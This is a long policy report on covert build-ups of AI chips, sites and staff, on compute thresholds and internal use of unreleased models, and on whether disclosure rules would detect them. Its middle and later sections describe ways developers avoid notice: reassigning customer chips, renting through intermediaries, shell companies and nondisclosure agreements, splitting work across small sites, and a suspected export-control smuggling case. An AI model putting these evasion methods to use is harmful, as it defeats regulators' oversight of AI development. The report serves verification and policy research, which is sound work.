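# Covert accumulation of AI compute and talent before capability jumps, and whether disclosure rules would detect it

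## What covert accumulation means

Covert accumulation in artificial intelligence occurs when a company or state gathers chips, data and skilled staff while hiding the effort, or its size and purpose, from outsiders. It can go on for months before outsiders see the AI system it produces. Several governments now require AI developers to disclose some of what they do. How much early warning those rules give depends on how much of a build-up they cover and whether anyone would notice a developer ignoring them.

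The AI systems in this report are models like those behind ChatGPT, each made up of a very large set of numbers. During *training*, computers adjust these numbers over weeks or months until the model predicts text, code or images well. *Inference* is running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task.

A model's capability depends mostly on four inputs: compute, algorithms, data and talent. Compute is computing capacity for developing or running AI systems, chiefly specialised chips in data centres. Algorithms are the training methods, data are the text, code and worked examples the model learns from, and talent is the people who know which experiments are worth running. One input can partly replace another (a better algorithm gets the same result from fewer chips), so a developer short of chips may still be able to compete. Regulators still look at compute first because chips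 are physical objects that can be counted. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states might enforce international AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) observe that the proposed agreements rest largely on control of hardware.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s, or operations per second, is the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. A cluster that runs for twice as long at the same FLOP/s performs twice as many FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute or a cluster speed above which a legal duty applies, and the choice of unit can affect when that duty begins. A threshold in FLOP/s can take effect as soon as someone switches the cluster on, while a threshold in FLOP may take effect only once a training run is under way, unless the rule also covers planned runs.

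AI chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. If a newer chip is two and a half times as fast as an H100, 40,000 of them equal 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### From money to release

A developer that starts from nothing goes through roughly these stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who outside normally knows |
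|---|---|---|
| Money | The developer raises capital or borrows | Investors and lenders |
| Sites and power | It buys or leases land and buildings and contracts for electricity | Landowners, power companies, planning offices |
| Chips | It orders chips or rents them from a cloud provider | The seller or the provider |
| Staff | It hires researchers and engineers | Their former employers |
| Experiments | It tests methods in many small training runs | Almost nobody |
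| Main training run | It trains the full model | Almost nobody |
| Internal use | Its staff put the model to work | Sometimes a few outside testers |
| Release | Customers get access | Everyone |

In practice the stages overlap, and an established company is hiring and ordering chips all the time. The early stages are not always secret either. Companies often announce large data centres, and satellite pictures of the biggest are easy to find. But *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post whose author warns that it may not be rigorous, argues that a data centre that serves weak models to consumers looks much like one that runs powerful models for the company's own use, and that most of the construction would be over before any burst of rapid progress began. The public can therefore see the construction and still learn about the model only at release.

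Internal use, the least familiar of these stages, is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Researchers disagree about what it covers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) would count every model that does privileged work inside a laboratory (AI research, generation of training data, safety testing, upkeep of core systems), even if the public can use the same model, and rejects definitions based on exclusive access. It calls models that only the developer can use "unreleased models". The broader definition suits people concerned about how much autonomy a company gives its models. For early notice, exclusive access matters, because the public already knows about a model it can use.

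According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), the decisions companies make about internal systems today determine which public systems will exist, and when.

### A model known by its mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published mathematics produced by a model that the public could not use. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results, from about 4,000 problems that the company had given the model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the work to an "internal frontier model" that the company was "working to responsibly release", but gives no release date.

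This model's history is unusually well documented because OpenAI had already disclosed part of it. According to the company's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), training began on 28 August. On 1 September the company put the model to work on the open Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. By 5 September about 10,000 software agents running on the model had resolved one of them, on whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI announced the result on 8 September and described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", its newest commercial model. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that the public had no access to the model. Later that month, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by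 its unreleased model*, OpenAI said the model had solved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training.

Outsiders have more reason to believe this than most claims about unreleased models, because mathematicians can check a proof without access to whatever produced it. Checking has found faults. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports, citing Retraction Watch, that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October over a sign error and revised 14 others. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team under Anders Hansen found that the computer-checked version of the fluid proof does not correspond to the written one, though Hansen thinks the computer-checked version solves the problem. Some of the results may still prove wrong, but it seems hard to dispute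 that the company had a model well ahead of its products.

OpenAI also decided what outsiders learned, and when. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, dated 26 October, announced three more discoveries, each with a different release strategy. One concerned Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. According to OpenAI's own dates, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, an irritated blog post on a Columbia University mathematics site, the model produced a proof of Yang–Mills existence on 9 September, 47 days before the announcement. OpenAI said it wanted to finish the computer-checked version first, which took until 16 October. Even then, OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it, Hindustan Times reported.

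There were similar cases earlier in 2026. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems in February. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an unreleased model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, and adds ten further results. OpenAI said those ten came from "an internal version of Astra, our next major model", as quoted by Willison (2026) on 1 August. In each case, outsiders could judge the unreleased model only by the results its owner chose to publish.

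Other models also seem to have been used internally before release, though less eventfully. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as apparent examples. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and a delay of that sort is hardly suspicious. The known gaps run from weeks to about half a year. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If that is the mathematics model or a descendant of it, which is only a guess, release came just under twelve weeks after training began.

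The gap may widen. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views*, half of the 20 participants who clearly answered the question expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. One participant described a middle way, in which a company trains a large model, never releases it, and sells cheaper models trained on its outputs. These are opinions from a small sample, and the interviews also suggested that the need for revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting could work against secrecy.

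### Capability jumps

A capability jump is a large rise in what the best AI system can do within a period too short for outsiders to prepare. The mathematics results are a rough example. By 1 August OpenAI had presented ten results on long-standing problems from an internal version of Astra. In September it claimed more than 100 open problems for the newer model after less than a month of training, as Business Standard reported. These counts are the company's own and come from different sets of problems, so they don't measure the size of the jump. Measuring it would require giving both models the same test under the same conditions. The time needed to prepare also varies. A bank might harden its computer systems in a few months, but few legislatures could draft and pass a law in that time.

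*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* predicts, in an exchange with a sceptical reader, that progress will seem smooth inside AI companies and abrupt outside them. If a company keeps releasing a model every six months while progress doubles in speed, each release will be twice as large a step. Similarly, a three-month lag between internal and public models could matter a great deal in a fast year even if it hardly mattered in a slow one. The reader replied that acceleration need not feel abrupt if it is gradual and predictable, and that a cleverer model is not always proportionally more useful. Both objections are fair, but the first depends on outsiders having information from which to predict progress.

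Some of the information regulators would need is held inside the companies. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a series of internal measurements of perplexity, which gauges how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* reports that perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model, the level at which original results on open mathematical problems began to appear. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.7 but cannot say which ones, and he concedes that many earlier leaps surprised the company. Even a regulator who knew about every chip and every internal measurement could therefore expect a large advance without knowing what it would be.

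### Confidential and concealed

The word "covert" can describe two situations that call for different remedies. A build-up is *confidential* if a developer lawfully keeps it from the public and no rule requires the developer to report it. It is *concealed* if someone hides it in breach of a duty to report or of a prohibition. For example, if a start-up tells nobody about its cluster in a country with no reporting rule, the build-up is confidential. It would be concealed if the law required the start-up to declare the cluster, or if the chips had arrived in violation of an export ban.

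Covert and merely confidential accumulation can look identical to outsiders. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an inventory by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner, so hidden facilities could exist. The same chips could just as easily belong to ordinary firms that never had a reason to publish their purchases. Most of what outsiders cannot see is probably just confidential, though nobody has the data to prove it.

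Established laboratories have the most to keep secret, and many of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets. A company known to need a large plot beside a power line will pay more for it. A company that fears a hostile state will steal its model has reason to say little about what the model can do, and a public release lets competitors train cheap imitations on the model's outputs. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds motives that a regulator would like less. A company may fear that visible progress will spur its rivals on, or that its government will slow it down or take it over.

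A new company with rich backers has the same worries about land prices and trade secrets, and it has no product yet that would reveal its buildup. But it also has more to lose from silence, since publicity helps a young firm hire and most investors want to see users and revenue. Export controls give some companies other reasons for secrecy. US rules restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, so a Chinese developer may want to hide chips it should never have received, or to avoid drawing attention to the supplier of chips it bought lawfully before the rules tightened.

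States habitually keep military projects secret, and they would have strong reason to hide work on a technology that promised a decisive advantage. A state that had signed an agreement to limit AI development could also use secrecy to cheat. Unlike the other three, a state writes its own domestic disclosure rules and can exempt itself from them.

### Two questions

Early notice is useful because it gives people time to act. Independent testers can examine a model before it is widely used, and the operators of hospitals and power grids can repair weaknesses that a stronger model would find. Legislators can change a rule while the change still affects the outcome. Governments can negotiate, which is easier before one of them has a lead to protect. A model can be dangerous even if the developer never releases it, because it could be stolen. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About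 Internal Deployments?* points out that outsiders find it especially hard to assess an unreleased system, and so to judge how much damage a thief could do with it. But news that one company is far ahead may lead the others to race harder, and a detailed public report would also help thieves and competitors. A confidential report to an authority avoids some of these problems.

Whether a rule requires a developer to report a build-up is a separate question from whether anyone would find out if the developer failed to report it. Even perfect inspectors would find no breach in a confidential build-up, because no rule requires the developer to report it. Where a strict law does require reporting, honest developers may comply while the developer that matters most goes undetected.

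Regulators have no independent way to establish which internal systems exist. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* calls the result circular, because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. Regulators therefore need evidence that does not come from the developer, and how much they need depends on the purpose. For an international agreement, Koopmanschap and Barten count detection as successful only if no facility above the threshold remains unknown. A disclosure law can work with less complete detection, as long as discovery is likely enough to deter developers from hiding. The likelihood required depends on the penalty and on what a few months' lead is worth to the developer.

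## How much compute a capability jump needs, and how large it is physically

A build-up gets harder to hide as it grows, so it matters how big one has to be. For a single training run, the size follows from a simple formula:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Peak FLOP/s is a chip's theoretical maximum speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed a run achieves, always well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

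An H100 has a peak speed of about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 0.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP over 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Completing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time therefore takes about 29,000 chips. Each draws roughly 1.3 kW, including its share of the servers and cooling.

| Training compute | H100s for 100 days | Power | Rental cost | H100s for nine months | Chips 2.3 times as fast, for 100 days |
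|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | $1–2 million | 110 | 130 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | $11–21 million | 1,100 | 1,300 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 38 MW | $105–210 million | 11,000 | 13,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 380 MW | $1.1–2.1 billion | 110,000 | 130,000 |

The rental costs are based on the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour assumed in Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). The last column is based on Google's TPUv7, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100.

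People who want to limit AI development disagree about how large a training run must be to be dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten compare draft international agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed size, and the limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand.

The hardware for the table's top row would take up little space. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container, so three containers would be enough for 10²⁴ FLOP. They estimate that a facility for 10,000 would cover roughly 2,000 square metres, so the chips for 10²⁶ FLOP would take up a little less than a football pitch. The electricity use is more noticeable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) equates 1.9 GW with about 1.5 million average American homes, or just under 1.3 kW per home, so each H100 in the table draws about as much power as one home.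 Satellite searches become reliable at around 10 MW, which falls between the second and third rows.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that distributed training could let several modest sites, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, carry out one large training run together. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

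### How firm the numbers are

A longer run needs fewer chips and less power, and the rental bill stays the same because the number of chip-hours does not change. The 10²⁶ run would draw 14 MW instead of 38 if it were stretched to nine months. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, presumably because faster chips and better methods arrive while the run is still going. A developer that cared more about secrecy than speed might accept the delay.

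Newer chips reduce the number of machines needed but not the number of H100-equivalents, and they reduce power only modestly. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has 1.112 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI. With a typical allowance for cooling and other overheads, it uses about 1.1 kW per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the H100-equivalents in the bottom row would need about 320 MW instead of 380 MW.

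Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise and faster, also helps. For models trained that way Denain and Wu assume a peak speed about half as high again, which would cut each row by a third. (Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds to define an H100-equivalent, but says the choice seldom changes how chips compare with one another.)

The 40% utilisation is the assumption most likely to be too generous. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for the H800, a version of the H100 designed to comply with US export controls, with slower memory and links between chips. At 20% utilisation, every row doubles. Over their full range of prices and utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost between about $120 million and $560 million.

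Buying costs more upfront, but the buyer keeps the cluster. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, cost about $35 billion for roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. At that price, about $50,000 per H100-equivalent including buildings, the 10²⁶ cluster would cost about $1.5 billion and the 10²⁷ cluster $15 billion. A rich start-up could raise $1.5 billion, but only states and the largest companies could afford $15 billion.

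### Against the world's stock

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which is almost certainly a count of H100-equivalents. The number comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset, which measures computing power in that unit, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Some of it was not yet installed. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running if chips take three months to go from sale to use, or about 12 million if they take six.

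Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had risen 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would grow from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 52 million at the end of 2026. Estimating from annual additions gives a similar total. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million H100-equivalents were new that year, and Epoch AI finds that additions grow about 2.5-fold annually. That implies about 33 million more in 2026, for a total of about 53 million. Both totals are extrapolations, but 50 million seems a reasonable working figure.

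If the world's AI compute totals 50 million H100-equivalents, the cluster for 10²⁶ FLOP is about 0.06% of it and the cluster for 10²⁷ FLOP about 0.6%. Nobody could find either cluster by subtracting the known chips from the total, because the total is too uncertain. Most of the estimates in *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Even a 10% error in a total of 20 million would be two million H100-equivalents, almost seven times the largest cluster in the table. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped that many in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

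The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, equivalent to running nearly 150,000 H100s for 100 days. Epoch AI has also found that training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, and on that trend someone should have passed 10²⁷ FLOP by now. But Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, so the largest run in the world may well be one that no outsider has measured. If so, it is a confidential build-up of compute, probably inside publicly known data centers.

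The largest sites could now complete a once-frontier training run in days. At 40% utilisation, all of Colossus 2 would take under three days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, about 13 days to match Grok 4's total and less than four weeks to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100-equivalents. The cluster for 10²⁶ FLOP would have been more than a third of the largest site then, and is less than 3% of Colossus 2.

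China's known sites are smaller but could still support a large training run. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's compute, or about 78,000 H100-equivalents. That would be enough for about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days if Huawei's chips reached the same utilisation, which is a generous assumption.

### What the main run leaves out

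Everything above covers one successful run. Before that run, a developer tests methods at several scales, abandons runs that go wrong, trains models it will never release, and uses existing models to generate *synthetic data* (artificial text and worked examples) for training the new one.

Denain and Wu estimated how much this adds for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their spending on research and development compute in their listing documents. Denain and Wu used the formula above and a price per chip-hour to estimate the cost of the final training runs for the models each company had released, then compared that cost with the disclosed spending. They also compared the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

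| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The error bars are wide, and much of MiniMax's higher share comes from one family of video models whose cost Denain and Wu had to guess. Without that family, the share drops to about 12%.

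So the whole effort takes four to ten times as much compute as the final runs. A developer that wanted one model of 10²⁶ FLOP and spread all the work over a year would need 35,000 to 83,000 H100s throughout, drawing 46 to 108 MW. For 10²⁷ FLOP it would need 350,000 to 830,000, and the upper figure is about three-quarters of Colossus 2's computing power. A project with a single goal might need less compute than a company with a range of products, since the shares in the table cover every model released in the period.

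Denain and Wu caution that they measured spending, and that experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, so the gap in FLOP is smaller. Spending is the better guide to physical size, because an idle chip still needs a building and a power connection.

Their estimates do not divide the rest of the spending between experiments, synthetic data and other work, so any finer breakdown is a guess. Two of these uses still deserve attention because they are growing and a count of training FLOP captures them poorly.

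One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Producing the attempts is inference, which uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilisation for it in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix, which suggests that outsiders don't know the number well. At 10%, a chip delivers a quarter of the FLOP assumed in the first table, so a developer needs four times the chips for the same total.

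The other is inference for AI agents that do research. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the equations of fluid motion were running a model, which adds to its training compute only if the results go back into training. *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That growth cannot last a year, because it would amount to a 4,000-fold increase, but even a short period of it could change how a laboratory divides its chips.

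Inference also gives established companies a reserve of chips that newcomers and hidden projects without customers lack. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and inference, which was mostly for customers. A company with hundreds of thousands of chips serving customers could move some of them to research without buying more, if it were willing to lose the revenue.

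### Why the need falls

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. If that amount fell by two-thirds each year, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and the cluster would shrink from 29,000 H100s to about 3,300. If it fell by 90% each year, the same reduction would take one year. Any fixed compute threshold therefore covers fewer of the important models over time.

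It is harder to say how fast the compute needed for a capability jump is falling. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. These figures can't be used as a rate for training, because they concern inference and reflect cheaper chips and lower prices as well as better algorithms.

There may be no single rate of algorithmic progress for training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that several of the most important algorithmic advances bring different benefits at small and large scales. A gain measured in the biggest laboratories may therefore be a poor guide to what a small project could achieve.

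Discovering the advances can take little compute. Scher reports that Barnett investigated the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 models and found that about half had taken less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. By the formula above, eight H100s would perform 10²¹ FLOP in under four days, at a rental cost of one or two thousand dollars. Scher calls this much compute effectively undetectable. Even the strictest agreement in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would begin monitoring only at 16 H100s.

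However, the other half of the innovations took more compute. The count covers ideas that ended up in successful models, so it presumably leaves out the many that failed, and Meta and DeepSeek still had to train the models. Scher adds that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments do badly in large ones, and researchers can only find out which by running larger experiments. A secret group with eight chips might therefore have a brilliant idea but be unable to confirm that it works at scale.

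### Could a small hidden stock produce a jump?

The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, argues in its scenario "AI 2040: Plan A" that a covert project would progress slowly. In one branch, the covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, around half of them used for AI research. Open research therefore has about 200 times as much compute as the covert project, which should fall steadily behind if compute is a main driver of progress.

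An algorithmic advance could make up the difference, but it would have to be very large. A 200-fold advantage equals nearly five years of progress if efficiency improves threefold a year, and more than two years if it improves tenfold. None of these improvements could be known to anyone else, so the hidden project would have to find them before rivals that could run 200 times as many experiments. That is possible, especially if the breakthrough is of a kind that can be made with eight chips, but it seems unlikely.

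Leaks are a more serious problem for the argument, because a covert project could use what the open ones discover. This is one of the main reasons the scenario's plan has the open projects advance more by adding compute than by improving algorithms, which leaves less to leak. No such arrangement exists now. Companies compete on algorithms and publish some of them, and their staff change jobs. Even if the covert project obtained every leaked method, it would match its rivals' algorithms but still have only a two-hundredth of their research compute.

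Scher notes that it is not publicly established how much a shortage of compute limits frontier research, and that earlier work on automated research reaches conflicting conclusions. If the limit is mild and AI agents can supply many good ideas, 500,000 H100-equivalents might accomplish much more than the ratio suggests.

Whether a project is slow also depends on how fast others are moving. In 100 days, 500,000 H100s could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than three times the total for Grok 4. While others are advancing quickly, a project of that size would probably stay behind them and cause no capability jump, but it could pass the frontier if an agreement had stopped everyone else. A given hidden stock of chips is therefore more dangerous when the restrictions on everyone else are more effective.

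Experience with developers short of compute fits this picture. Epoch AI describes DeepSeek as close behind OpenAI on at least some benchmarks, with a fraction of the training compute. *Data Insights* found in October 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. These companies have shown that they can follow closely, which is much cheaper than leading. Denain and Wu say a follower can read publications and listen to rumours, train on a leading model's outputs, or merely learn that something is possible. They report that Anthropic has said MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. A follower should need fewer experiments and so devote a larger share of its compute to final training runs, but the spending data are inconclusive, since MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai doesn't.

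A hidden project that trails the leading companies could still do harm. A model that can break into a power grid's computers is dangerous even if a better one exists, and a project with tens of thousands of chips might match last year's leading models. It would need to copy the leading companies' work, though, and the more they keep secret, the less it can copy.

A jump beyond the frontier would most likely come from a developer that already has the chips it needs. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it did not need a hidden site to train its mathematics model. A tenth of that compute could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in five and a half months.

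## How compute is built up without public notice

The least visible way to gather compute for a capability jump is to reassign chips that already serve customers. This requires no new building permits or server orders. The developer's operations staff know about the change, and if the company rents the chips, the cloud provider may notice a new pattern of use. Customers may get slower answers or tighter usage limits, but that also happens when a product becomes popular. Outsiders don't learn about the change until the company announces what it produced, which it may never do.

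A developer without that reserve has to rent or buy chips, and then somebody outside the company must know.

### Renting chips

A developer that rents compute uses chips in a cloud provider's building. The provider knows who is paying, and its lenders and the maker of its servers often know too, but the public may see only the building. Epoch AI maps large data centres from satellite images and permits, and it warns that even a perfect analysis of a site can leave the group "in the dark about who uses it", according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for a particular site is sometimes secret.

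A deal in Malaysia shows how large a rented build-up can be. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to use 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips there. Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, would buy them for about $2.5 billion, roughly 25 times the value of the hardware it said it was then operating (about $100 million). A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so the order equals some 80,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, the chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks.

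US law barred ByteDance from buying those chips for use in China, but not from renting them elsewhere. Washington allowed such deals for years and they became extremely common across Asia, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. A US rule of November 2026 now restricts them. The Malaysian plan was confidential, and the public heard about it in March 2026 because people familiar with the deal talked to a newspaper. Someone who photographed the building and looked up its owner would have found Aolani, not ByteDance.

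Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* cites a New York Times report that another Malaysian data centre, known as A201, would open in 2027 and was expected to serve a large Chinese technology company. In both cases the press learned about the intended user before the chips were running. That is good warning by the standards of this field, but it depended on somebody being willing to talk.

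### Keeping the asset in another name

A developer that wants its own data centre can still keep it off its balance sheet. Usually the developer and an investment fund set up a separate company, which borrows the money and owns the buildings, and the developer pays rent. Meta announced an arrangement like this in October 2025 for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of a joint venture with about $27 billion in development costs. The structure kept most of the borrowing out of Meta's accounts, but it didn't hide the campus, which Meta had been advertising for months. A developer that didn't want publicity could use the same structure, and lenders and fund investors would then hold the details.

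Customers can also provide the money. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports, citing an unnamed source, that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, paid about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. The money went to the cloud company Megaspeed and several others, which pledged some of their assets in return. The source called such prepayments common in the industry, and they let a young cloud company buy chips it could not otherwise afford. They also mean that billions of dollars' worth of hardware can be held in the name of a company few people have heard of.

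### Land, power and code names

Building a site requires land, electricity and permission to build, so the landowner, the power company and some local officials have to know about it. Developers limit what everyone else knows with nondisclosure agreements, which forbid signatories to discuss the project, and with shell companies, which exist only to hold property or sign contracts. Tom's Guide's *States are starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers* describes how common these practices have become in the United States. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found nondisclosure agreements in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre, and warned that the true number could be higher. In Texas, shell companies and secrecy agreements have sometimes kept even state officials from working out who was behind a project.

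Much of the paperwork is still public. A project may first appear in a planning agenda, a land sale, a tax agreement, a utility filing or an application for a water or air permit. But it appears under an unfamiliar company name or a label such as "Project Nova", so a search for Amazon or Google finds nothing. The paperwork can also be spread across jurisdictions, so a search of one state's permits can miss part of a project. 404 Media reports that xAI put the gas turbines for its Colossus 2 data centre in Mississippi, across the state border from the site in Memphis, Tennessee, possibly to get faster approval.

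The backlash in 2026 was mostly about electricity, water and local democracy. On 18 August Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an executive order that bars state agencies under his authority from signing nondisclosure agreements with data-centre developers. The order also removes AI data centres from the state's fast-track permitting programme and requires more public disclosure before projects go ahead. Earlier in the year Microsoft had announced it would stop using nondisclosure agreements with local governments.

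The Pennsylvania ban, as Tom's Guide describes it, applies to agencies that answer to the governor. The Virginia agreements were with localities, so a similar ban would not have prevented them. Microsoft's promise covers local governments, but only in its own projects. Neither measure appears to stop a developer from buying land through a shell company.

If measures like these spread, outsiders will learn earlier where a site is, who owns it and how much electricity it needs. Well before any chips arrive, they can use the electricity figure in a planning file to put an upper limit on the training the site could support. For example, Tom's Guide cites a World Resources Institute estimate that a modern AI data centre can use as much power as 100,000 homes. At about 1.3 kW per home, that is 130 MW, or enough for roughly 100,000 H100s.

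A planning file can't establish how the chips will be used, since a tenant can switch them from serving customers to training without altering the building. To find out, a planning officer would have to ask about contracts that may not exist yet.

### Several smaller sites

Epoch AI told 404 Media that data centres below 100 MW, which are easier to miss, could add up to a significant amount of compute. Even one site just under 100 MW could hold about 77,000 H100s and complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in less than six weeks. Four of them would have enough chips for 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, if the developer could split one training run across them.

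A developer might not need to keep all its compute in one place. Most research compute is used for work other than final training runs, and much of that work consists of separate jobs that can run at different sites without fast links between them. The developer could do its main training run in one large, publicly known building and spread the rest of the work across other sites.

Each small site has its own landowner, power company and planning office, so more outsiders know about some part of the build-up. But each of them knows about only one piece, and in most places nobody is responsible for putting the pieces together. Splitting the work also makes it slower and more expensive, because the developer has to negotiate every site separately, pay for more staff and security, and accept delays when data moves between buildings.

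### Megaspeed

The channels above are lawful unless some other rule applies, but smuggling chips into China in violation of US export controls, in force since 2022, is illegal. The most thoroughly reported suspected case involves Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that took Alibaba's prepayments. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has found that it sent chips to China.

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. By June 2024 it had committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia hardware over the following year, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* relays a later Financial Times report that Chinese clients of a blacklisted server maker turned to executives who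 planned to buy an offshore company and present it as a cloud provider. One possible reason for buying a company instead of founding one, the newspaper reported, was that server makers could sell Nvidia systems in quantity only to customers with three years of corporate records and no Chinese majority owner.

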